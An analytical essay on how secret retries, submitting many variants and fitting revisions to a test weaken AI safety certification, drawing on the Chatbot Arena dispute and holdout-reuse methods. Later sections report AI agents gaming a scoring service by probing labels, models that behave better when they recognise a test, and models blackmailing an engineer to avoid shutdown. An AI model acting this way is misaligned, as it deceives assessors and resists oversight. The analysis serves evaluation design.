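An unsafe system nearly always has some chance of passing, but that chance may be so small that even many retries hardly matter. With the 400-trial test, it depends on how far the system is over the 5% threshold:

| True failure rate | One attempt | Up to 20 attempts | Up to 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 32% | 62% |
| 6% | 0.20% | 4% | 10% |
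| 8% | about 0.001% | about 0.02% | about 0.05% |

Suppose half of all systems fail 2% of the time and the rest fail 6%. Even after up to 20 secret attempts, a passing system has a 96% chance of being one of the better ones, slightly higher than for a single attempt in the earlier example. If the rest fail 5% of the time, that chance falls to 76%. Under a sharp test, secret retries therefore mostly let through systems close to the threshold, which is a weakness, but a much less serious one than letting through any system.

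What a late pass shows also depends on how well the test separates safer systems from less safe ones. Suppose an unchanged system passes the 400-trial test on its third attempt. If its failure rate is either 2% or 6%, there is an 84% chance that it is 2%, because a system that fails 6% of the time rarely passes on its third attempt. If the possible rates are 2% and 5%, the chance that it is 2% is only 37%. A pass on the third attempt therefore counts against a system on some tests but not on others.

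McManus and Ludka give an extreme example. Cha Sa-soon, a 68-year-old South Korean woman, passed the theory part of her driving test on the 950th attempt. The test had 40 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, and the pass mark was 60%, or 24 right. Someone guessing every answer would pass about once in 350,000 attempts, and so would have only about a 0.3% chance of passing in 950. (McManus and Ludka's figure of one in 1.7 million is the chance of getting at least 25 right.) Her scores had also risen gradually, according to the *New York Times*. But a candidate with a 45% chance of getting each question right would pass about one attempt in 25, and would probably pass within a month of daily tests. Unlimited attempts can therefore let through people who nearly know enough, even when the test almost never passes someone who is guessing.

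This protection disappears if a system can tell when an assessor is testing it. In deVadoss's example, a 6% system that behaves better under test passes 8.7% of attempts if it recognises only half of the test cases, so it has an 84% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

### How much an attempt costs

Resubmitting an unchanged system is worthwhile if the chance of a pass, multiplied by its value, exceeds the cost of an attempt. If a system passes 5% of the time, a pass must be worth more than 20 times that cost. A 6% system passes the 400-trial test about once in 500 attempts, so a pass must be worth about 500 times the cost. If an attempt cost $50,000, the pass would have to be worth about $25 million, which is a large sum for a small company's chatbot but perhaps not for a flagship model.

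Developers don't always know whether their systems are safe, and they learn from failures too. In the example with even odds, the developer estimates a 48% chance of passing the first attempt. Its estimate for the next attempt drops to 13% after one failure and 6% after two. If a pass is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the developer will try a second time and then give up. A relying party who knows the developer will stop after two attempts can be 91% confident in a passing system, even without seeing the failures. But if a pass is worth more than 20 times the cost, the developer never has a reason to stop trying, because its estimate never falls below 5%.

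*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models this kind of situation as a game. One party runs experiments in private, pays for each one and can hide the bad results. The other party sees only what the experimenter chooses to show. The paper proves that, if the experiments are accurate enough, the experimenter can still persuade the other party by showing enough favourable results. In the running example, a safe system needs between five and six attempts on average to collect five passes, while an unsafe system needs 100. The cost of so many attempts discourages a developer who has begun to suspect that its system is unsafe.

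However, they find that persuasion becomes impossible if the experimenter can show only a limited number of results and either the stakes are high or the experiments are cheap. A single pass-or-fail certificate is the strictest such limit. This finding is the strongest theoretical support for the argument against unlimited resubmission, although the model is not backed by data and assumes that hidden experiments leave no trace.

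Requiring a system to pass twice in a row would help even if attempts cost nothing. An unsafe system would pass only one in 400 double tests, so a system that passed after up to 20 secret double tests would be 95% likely to be safe, the same as one that passed a single test on its only attempt. However, safe systems would pass only 81% of double tests. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a response to Ioannidis, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make the equivalent point about science, that replication makes a positive finding more likely to be true.

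In the doctors' exam that McManus and Ludka studied, few candidates persisted for long. The exam, for membership of Britain's Royal Colleges of Physicians, has three parts, which candidates could retake without limit from 1999. Among the 10,951 doctors in the data who passed all three, only 2.8% needed more than six attempts at any one part, although that leaves out people who gave up. But each part was held only three times a year, and candidates had to revise for it. An automated test of an AI system need not impose either delay.

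### Changes that make the system safer

McManus and Ludka examined whether doctors who pass a resit have improved or just had better luck. They analysed 70,856 attempts at the first part of the exam by 39,335 candidates, using a statistical model that separates lasting changes in a candidate's level from chance variation. On average, candidates were still improving at their tenth attempt, though by less each time. Some candidates also appeared to have a ceiling below the pass mark, so they could pass only by luck. The study measured improvement in exam performance, not in how well the doctors treated patients.

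The comparison with AI systems is imperfect because doctors study between attempts, while an unchanged configuration does not improve. But if the developer revises the system between attempts, even a small chance of a successful repair makes a pass much stronger evidence of safety. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of making an unsafe system safe and never makes a safe system unsafe. A system that passes within 20 secret attempts is then 83% likely to be safe, compared with 61% if nothing changes. For a system known to have passed on the third attempt, the probability rises from 17% to 71%. Two failures make it very unlikely that the original system was safe, but they are weaker evidence about a system that the developer has since revised.

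The attempt record therefore needs to show what changed between attempts as well as how many there were. An improved result is weak evidence of a repair. Systems that fail have often been unlucky, so they tend to do better next time even if nothing changes, an effect known as regression to the mean. For example, an acceptable system with a 3.3% failure rate averages about 15 failures in the 400-trial tests that it fails. Without any change, it will average about 13 in its next test. A developer who had edited the prompt in between could easily attribute the improvement to the edit. Revisions can also fit a system to the test without making it safer.

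### New configurations and fresh tests

The argument breaks down completely if every attempt involves a new configuration, independent of the earlier ones, and a fresh test, with cases that neither the developer nor the system has met before. Suppose again that half of the configurations are safe. Then 47.5% of attempts end in a pass and 52.5% in a failure. The chance that the developer's first pass comes on attempt k, and goes to a safe configuration, is

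0.525^(k − 1) × 0.45

and the chance that the first pass comes on attempt k at all is

0.525^(k − 1) × 0.475

Dividing one by the other gives 0.45/0.475, or 94.7%, whatever the value of k. The 19 failures belonged to other configurations, so the twentieth is as trustworthy after its pass as the first would have been, even if those failures are hidden.

The chance that a passing configuration is safe depends on how many of the configurations the developer submits are safe. If 20% are safe, a configuration that passes has an 82% chance of being safe. If 5% are safe, the chance is 49%. Ioannidis gives a more extreme case from genetics, in which about ten out of 100,000 gene variants affect the risk of schizophrenia. A positive result in a study with reasonable statistical power raises the chance that a particular variant affects the risk from 0.01% to only about 0.12%.

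A developer's earlier failures become relevant again if relying parties don't know how good its configurations usually are. Suppose half of all developers submit safe configurations 90% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. A pass on the first attempt then means a 94% chance that the configuration is safe, but a pass after two failures means a 62% chance, even if all three configurations are independent. The failures matter mainly because they suggest that the configuration came from one of the weaker developers.

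Real attempts will usually fall between an unchanged retry and an independent new configuration. Two versions of an agent that use different prompts but the same model probably share many of the model's faults. If a fault in the model causes most of the failures, changing the prompt is closer to retrying the same configuration. An assessor should therefore treat a configuration as new only if the developer has changed something that could plausibly affect the failures.

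### How the rules affect what developers submit

Unlimited resubmission can also make passes less informative by lowering the quality of what developers submit. In Bertola's model, students weigh the effort of studying against the reward for passing. If they can study more after a failure, their best plan is to sit the exam early with little preparation, because they might be lucky. Even when they must do all their studying before the first attempt, most students prepare less if they have more chances. In one borderline case, a student would prepare enough to be certain of passing a one-off exam, but with two attempts available prepares only enough for a 50% chance on each, or 75% overall. Very weak students are the exception, because extra attempts can make it worthwhile for them to start studying. The model is theoretical, but Bertola notes that laboratory experiments with a single retake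 have also found lower preparation.

An AI developer faces a similar choice between testing a system thoroughly itself and letting the assessor find out whether it is ready. If free resubmission caused the share of submitted configurations that are safe to fall from 50% to 5%, the chance that a passing system is safe would fall from 95% to 49%, even if every submission were a new configuration with a fresh test. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI.

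Economists and statisticians have studied the same problem in drug approval, where a company decides whether to pay for a clinical trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) notes that looser standards of evidence encourage companies to run more trials of less promising drugs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that the regulator sees data only from companies that choose to apply, so its error rate depends on their private information, attitude to risk and potential profits. Large potential profits can make a trial worthwhile even for a doubtful drug. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) also assumes that the company has to pay before it can generate any evidence.

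*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models companies that choose both whether to apply and how much evidence to collect. Under some cost conditions in this model, a looser standard can make a company less likely to pass. Any change to the rules may therefore change the mix of applicants, and with it the share of passes that are false.

### Two meanings of the false-pass rate

A hospital about to buy a certified system may ask how often the assessment gives false passes because it wants to know the chance that this particular pass is false. A regulator asking the same question may want to know the chance that a developer will ever obtain a false pass. The textbook chapter *Large-scale Hypothesis Testing and FDRs* calls the second quantity the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one such error in a series of tests.

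The chance that a given pass is false can differ widely from the chance that a developer gets at least one false pass. Suppose a developer submits 20 independent configurations, half of them safe, and keeps every pass. Each pass has a 5% chance of being false, but the developer has a 40% chance of getting at least one false pass. More submissions would raise the second probability towards 100% without changing the first.

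deVadoss finds the same divergence in a simulation of deployments that have to requalify 24 times. Each time, there is a 70% chance that the system fails 2% of trials and a 30% chance that it fails 5%, exactly at the threshold. The assessor uses 400 trials but permits a 5% chance of a false pass instead of 2.5%, which raises the cut-off to 12 failures. In 23% of the simulated series, the developer gets at least one false pass. Yet only about 1.6% of all the passes are false, because acceptable systems make up most of the applicants and usually pass.

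*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes actions one after another and carries out the first one that a checker approves. The checker has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each bad proposal. If every proposal is bad, the chance that the checker approves one is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after 50, and every approval is false. The 5% limit applies to a single bad proposal, so it does not determine the chance of a false approval over several attempts or the share of approvals that are false.

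deVadoss suggests that the share of passes that are false is arguably what a regulator cares about. That seems right for products whose failures do limited harm, where a buyer mainly needs to know how far to rely on a certificate. It is less convincing where a single bad system could do great damage. If 100 developers each went through deVadoss's series, they would receive about 1,600 passes, and about 26 of those would be false.

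## Submitting many variants and reporting the best

Developers nearly always try many configurations before they release one. A team building the agent that approves product reviews might write 30 prompts, run each on the team's own test cases and submit the best one for assessment, which is ordinary development. Configuration shopping means putting several configurations through the assessment itself and presenting only the one that passed or scored best. Both may involve the same number of configurations, but in shopping the reported result comes from the same test that was used to choose the configuration.

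*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes a method that separates choosing a configuration from testing it. Each configuration of an agent gets a readiness score on a development set of tasks, then a pass or fail on an exam made of different tasks. In the experiments, one configuration failed the exam despite having the same readiness score as the weakest configuration that passed. A separate exam protects relying parties only if the developer enters a single, already chosen configuration. A developer who sends all 30 prompts to the exam and shows one pass has used the exam to choose the prompt.

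### Why the best of several scores is too good

Every test score includes some luck, and the best of many scores usually had more than its share. Suppose a developer makes several variants that all fail exactly 5% of the time, so none of them deserves to pass deVadoss's 400-trial test, which permits 11 failures:

| Variants tested | Average failures of the best one | Chance that at least one passes |
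|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 13.6 | 17% |
| 27 | 11.8 | 40% |
| 50 | 10.9 | 62% |

The best of 50 variants looks nearly twice as safe as a single one, even though all 50 are equally unsafe. The last column uses the same formula that applies to secret retries of a single system.

The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. If a single score has a probability F(x) of being at most x, then N independent scores have a probability F(x)^N of all being at most x. That is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a single one whenever luck plays any part. When scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N exceeds the average by roughly

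σ × √(2 ln N)

This formula somewhat overestimates the gain when N is small. For 50 variants it gives 2.8σ, while the true figure is about 2.25σ. But the gain does grow slowly, as the formula implies. Going from 10 variants to 50 increases it by a little under half.

### Private tests before Llama 4

The best-documented case in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts these votes, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their battles.

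Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the model they preferred. The site's public datasets left these tests out. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. (The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the scores.)

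Twenty-seven of the unreleased models were Meta's, according to their own responses. Google had ten, Amazon had seven and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. It released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them entered the main leaderboard in second place.

These counts rely on the models' self-identification, which is not always accurate. Meta was also preparing for a launch during those three months, so other developers may have run as many tests at other times. Private testing was still common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

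Developers also get users' prompts from private tests and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement seems specific to Arena-style questions. The operators object that a language model judged these comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much a score based on human votes would rise.

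### How much the extra variants were worth

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much the company gained from them. The researchers instead ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

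LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. But it doesn't undermine the experiment, which was meant to show that a developer can gain from noise by discarding the lower score. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to explain by luck alone, so one of them probably appealed more to voters. The experiment shows that the advantage exists, but two pairs are too few to give much idea of its average size.

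Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain from testing many variants and reporting the best, and its results have changed. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text now gives about 50 points from testing 20. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants and the rival submitted only one.

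The operators put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the difference from Singh and colleagues' estimate. The operators simulated identical submissions, so their estimate includes only luck. Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants differed in quality, and the operators object that the size of those differences was arbitrary.

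The two sides nearly agree on how large a gain luck alone produces. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses the rough formula above to calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The exact calculation gives about 14 points, close to the operators' figure of 11.

The remaining disagreement is about whether real differences between variants should count as bias. In another of the appendix's examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 gains about 56 points. Luck accounts for only about 9% of the variation, so roughly nine-tenths of the winner's lead would remain after a new round of voting. The operators argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They are right that such a gain is real, but a variant that pleases the Arena's voters more is not necessarily better at other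 work. Submitting several variants is also unfair to developers who don't know they can do the same.

### Who knew the rules, and who was complaining

The operators deny that they favoured large companies. They say that a policy public since March 2024 let any developer submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. The programmer Simon Willison quoted that policy on his blog the following month (Willison (2024)), and it did offer anonymous tests of unreleased models. But the operators also promised in their reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests that the old policy was unclear on this point, which could explain why no academic laboratories took part in the private tests.

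Singh and several of the other researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that a Cohere model was appearing in few battles. The paper discloses this. Some of their co-authors came from universities, including Princeton and Stanford. According to the operators, Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had done no private testing before their study. Their ties to Cohere are a good reason to check the paper's estimates, especially the 100-point figure. Those ties matter less for the count of 27 Meta variants, which the operators do not dispute in their reply.

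The paper proposes that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and that developers disclose how many variants they tested. It also proposes a public limit on private variants, which would apply to the whole company because outsiders cannot check which model a variant belongs to. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck adds about 5 points to the top score among three identical variants and about 13 points among 27, so a limit of three would remove more than half of the gain from testing 27.

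In one place the paper suggests a limit of three variants at a time, and in another a cap for each model launch. The difference would matter because a developer limited to three at a time could still test 27 variants in nine batches. The paper's other recommendations concern how often the site shows each model to voters and how it retires old ones.

### The version of Maverick that Meta did not release

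The Llama 4 model that reached second place, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the Maverick that Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version to the site. According to the news site Skila AI, the experimental version scored 1417, while the released one came 32nd.

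Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun said he had barely been involved in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was describing other people's work.

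Reporting the best of many variants is a separate problem from releasing a different model than the one tested. If Meta had tested only the experimental Maverick, its score would have contained no selection effect, but users would still have learned little from it about the model they could download. More votes would have made the score more precise, but no more informative about the downloadable model.

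### What the Arena changed

In their reply, the operators promised to mark a released model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had received another 2,000 votes. The policy LMArena (2025) published that September has a broader but less precise rule. It calls the score of every model that had an anonymous test before release "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive. The label appeared on the leaderboard on September 18, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

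New votes reduce the effect of luck, but the policy doesn't require the site to discard the old ones. If 27 identical variants each receive 3,000 votes, luck gives the winner about 13 extra points. Another 2,000 votes would reduce that to about 8 points if the site counted all 5,000, and would remove it if the site counted only the new ones. The Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. The changelog doesn't give a reason.

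A later rule deals with substitutions like Maverick's. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (version of April 30, 2026) allows a developer to have a score published up to two weeks before a model's general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

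Arena has not adopted the proposals to publish every score and limit variants. As of October 2026, its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allowed developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. It set no limit on the number of variants beyond the site's capacity. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a model was its developer's only candidate or the best of 27.

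### From a ranking to a safety pass

The Arena case shows that large developers will test many variants and keep the results private when the rules permit it and a prominent ranking is at stake. A safety pass that let a company sell its product would offer a similar reward, so similar behaviour is reasonable to expect. The evidence for this is only indirect, because Meta's variants competed for votes and no assessor gave them a safety verdict.

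The Arena's main leaderboards measure what people prefer. In October 2026 the Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. The index is closer to a safety test than the main leaderboards are, and the policy on unreleased models makes no exception for it. But it still ranks models against each other, which creates different incentives from a fixed threshold.

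A few lucky points can move a model past a rival on a leaderboard, but in pass-or-fail certification, luck matters only if it turns a fail into a pass. Shopping among identical variants, like retrying in secret, therefore mainly helps systems that are already close to the passing threshold.

If the variants differ, shopping can make a pass more trustworthy. Suppose one of 27 variants fails 2% of the time and the other 26 fail 5% of the time. If the developer submits one at random and it passes, there is a 64% chance that it is the good one. If the developer tests all 27 and submits the one with the fewest failures, that chance rises to about 90%, because the choice draws on much more testing. But a relying party who sees only the pass cannot distinguish this developer from one whose 27 variants all fail 5% of the time.

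A fresh 400-trial test of the chosen variant would help, since the good variant would usually pass it and a 5% variant rarely would. This would add few trials to the 10,800 the developer needed to compare all 27 variants. It works only if the developer cannot quietly submit the runner-up when its first choice fails.

Testing the selected variant on new cases does not help if it was selected because it behaves better under test than in use. Suppose all 27 variants fail 6% of the time in use, but one recognises every test case and, as in deVadoss's example, fails 60% less often under test. The chance that at least one variant passes rises from about 5% to 76%, and the one that passes will usually be the one that recognises tests. It would have the same advantage on new cases unless the assessor made them hard to distinguish from real use.

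## Revising after a failure: repair and fitting to the test

A developer needs to know why its system failed before repairing it, but the same information can help the system pass without a repair. Suppose the agent that approves product reviews fails 24 of 400 trials, or 6%, and the assessor hands over the records of all 24. In 14 of them, the agent published an email address that the reviewer had spelled out in words, such as "anna at example dot com". The developer could add a filter that recognises spelled-out addresses in general. If the 24 failures are typical, that would cut the true failure rate to about 2.5%. Or the developer could add the 24 reviews to a list of texts that the agent must never publish, which would leave the true rate at practically 6%.

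If the assessor reruns the same 400 cases, the version with the list has no failures and the version with the filter has ten, so the worse system gets the better result. On 400 fresh cases, the version with the list passes 0.2% of the time and the version with the filter about 70% of the time. Few developers would write such a list on purpose, but a developer that trains its model on the failed cases, or adjusts a prompt until those cases come out right, may unintentionally produce a similar effect, which statisticians call overfitting.

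### Four levels of detail

The assessor can choose how much to put in the failure report, which tells the developer why an attempt failed. For the review agent, the options might be:

| Level of detail | What the developer receives | Use in a repair | What the developer could fit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Fail" | Almost none, so the developer has to find the fault itself | Very little at first |
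| Category of failure | "14 of 24 failures published contact details" | Shows where to look | The kinds of failure that the test counts |
| Example cases | Three of the 24 reviews | May show a pattern, such as spelled-out addresses | Those reviews and others like them |
| Full transcripts | All 24 reviews, with every step the agent took | Shows how each failure came about | All 24 cases, and the assessor's habits in writing and grading them |

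Verdict-only reports are hardest on small developers, because a large company with its own testers can often find a fault without help. Full transcripts carry some risk even if the assessor never reuses a case. If every test review mentions an invented shop, a model trained on the transcripts could learn to be careful only when one appears.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, reports that feedback on specific attacks can help developers improve their safeguards. The institute had not yet worked out how much feedback it could share without revealing its full testing method.

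### What a bare verdict gives away

Suppose the assessor reuses the same 400 hidden cases and reports only a pass or a fail. The developer learns almost nothing about the cases from a run of failures, because it gets the same answer every time until the first pass and so cannot use the answers to fit its next version to the test. Each version that truly fails 5% of the time therefore has at most a 1.9% chance of being the first to pass, and the chance that any of 20 such versions passes first is at most 38%. With fresh cases every time, the figure was 32%, so reusing the cases adds little risk here.

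A mixture of passes and failures reveals more about the test. Suppose a developer retests every update on the same cases, and an update that affects only reviews written in capital letters turns a pass into a fail. The developer now knows that the test contains such reviews and that its agent was close to the limit. With enough such comparisons, it could work out much of what the test contains.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit the effect of this leak by counting the possible sequences of verdicts. After k verdicts there are up to 2^k sequences of passes and fails, and a developer could respond to each one with a different system. The chance that its next system passes by luck is therefore at most 2^k times the chance on fresh cases. For a system that fails 5% of the time, five verdicts raise the limit from 1.9% to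 61%, and after six the limit exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. But if at most one of 20 verdicts was a pass, only 21 sequences are possible, and the limit is 40%. These limits assume the worst case, in which the developer makes the best possible use of every verdict.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, that lets a developer learn more than a verdict from hidden cases. It uses two sets of cases drawn from the same mix: a practice set that the developer can see and a holdout set that only the assessor can see. When the developer asks how often a new version fails, the assessor measures the failure rate on both sets. If the two rates differ by less than a tolerance, say two percentage points, the assessor replies with the practice rate, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more, the assessor replies with the holdout rate plus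 a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget reaches zero, the assessor answers no more questions. The assessor also adds noise to the tolerance, which makes its exact value hard to find by trial and error.

Suppose the review agent fails 4% of the practice cases and 4.5% of the holdout cases. The developer receives a figure of 4%. It then tunes the agent until it fails only 1% of the practice cases, while the holdout rate stays at 4.5%. The gap is now 3.5 points, so the developer receives a figure near 4.5%. The developer learns that the improvement did not carry over to the holdout cases, and this answer uses up one unit of the budget.

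The number of holdout cases that the method needs grows in proportion to

ln(m/β)/τ² × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

where m is the number of questions, B is the budget, τ is the largest acceptable error and β is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Since m appears only inside logarithms, a developer can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of its versions overfit. However, the proof's constants are much too large for a safety test. With 20 questions, a budget of one, an error of two percentage points and a 2.5% chance of exceeding it, they call for about 31 million holdout cases.

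Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires in an experiment on artificial data. They created 10,000 practice records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. Nothing can predict such labels more than half the time. They picked 500 of the numbers that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored 63% on both sets and 50% on new data. When they repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about four points of the true accuracy. In another experiment, 20 of the numbers were related to the label, and the method still found a good classifier.

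*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related method that covers a wider range of hypotheses. It also keeps the data for exploring ideas separate from the data for confirming them.

### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have dealt with repeated submissions for years. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, entrants predict the labels of hidden test data, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how an entrant could exploit those scores without learning anything about the task. The entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50% and takes the majority answer to each question. Each of these lists is slightly better than chance on the test questions, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists for a test with 4,000 questions would produce a final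 list that scores about 61% on that test but only 50% on any other questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only if it is clearly better than the old one. The organiser sets a step, such as one percentage point. If a new version's failure rate is more than one step below the best rate published so far, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure. Suppose a developer submits versions of the review agent that fail 25, 23, 19 and 18 of the same 400 cases. The assessor publishes 6%, 6%, 5% and 5%. The second version failed 5.75% of cases, less than a point below the published 6%, so the developer can't tell whether the change helped.

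The Ladder works because the published rate can fall only a limited number of times, which limits the number of possible histories. For k submissions and n test cases, Blum and Hardt prove that its error grows no faster than

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

If the organiser publishes exact scores, the random-answer attack can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). No method can do better than about √(log(k)/n), which is far smaller when k is large.

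These limits matter mostly when there are hundreds of submissions. For 20 attempts, with a 2.5% chance that the error exceeds two percentage points, the Ladder's formula requires about 4 million cases. Twenty fresh tests could give the same guarantee with about 184,000 cases in total. The Ladder needs fewer cases than fresh tests only after about 400 attempts. Both case counts come from cautious formulas, and the Ladder often does better than its guarantee. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, its scores were only slightly biased, while ordinary scoring became badly wrong.

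A developer could get around the Ladder by submitting under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. An assessor would therefore have to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one developer.

### How much people and AI agents overfit

Overfitting in real competitions can be much milder than these attacks suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Public scores came from 3,600 test items and the final ranking from another 8,400. Overfitted submissions would have done worse on the second set. The 50 leading submissions did slightly better on it, though the difference was within the range of chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest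 entry clearly beats their previous one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

AI agents are less restrained. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in training language models, and let them submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Some agents used tricks that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others learned the correct labels for the test questions they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

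Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Any practical limit only made the agents plan their submissions more carefully. Testing on new datasets was more informative. Two methods the agents had found on one dataset both worked on mathematics problems, but only one worked on programming problems.

The label trick would be harder for a developer of a certified system, who submits a whole system and does not see the test questions. But many developers now use AI agents to revise their systems, and an agent told to get a pass may look for the easiest way to get one. The mild overfitting in the Kaggle contest is therefore poor evidence of how much overfitting to expect in certification.

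### Repairs that carry over to new situations

Anthropic has tested whether repairs to its own models work beyond the test that prompted them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these situations.

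The researchers first wrote thousands of situations like those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well. That cut the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved as it did, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. Yet training on these test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

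A different repair improved the model's behavior outside the test as well. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These are unlike the test, where the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. This training matched the best result of the direct approach with about 1/28 of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. Training another model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. All these tests were Anthropic's own and used older models, so other developers may get different results.

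How much a later pass shows depends on how the developer repaired the fault. If the developer trained the system on cases that resemble the test, a good result on more cases of that kind is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, even if the cases are new. The assessor would need to test for the same fault in a different kind of situation.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found a similar pattern when AI agents made the repairs. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models to correct one type of fault at a time. They knew the names of the benchmarks and saw the scores, but never saw a test case. In one experiment the fault was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. A team of agents that received scores from a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap between the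 original model's score and a perfect one. The agents had fitted their repair to that benchmark without seeing its test cases, since the same repair closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

Repairs carried over better when the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark does not improve. A repair that closed 80% of one gap and none of another would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. For all ten faults in the study, the leading repair also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. This approach requires more testing, and somebody has to find or build several good benchmarks for every fault. Anthropic also notes that the researchers did not check whether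 the improvements last through extensive further training.

### Rebuilding an emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) follows one system through a failed assessment, a rebuild and a second assessment. The system, part of an art installation, reads viewers' faces and changes the course of a film to suit their emotions. The researchers assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original software was no longer in active development, so they rebuilt it so they could change it.

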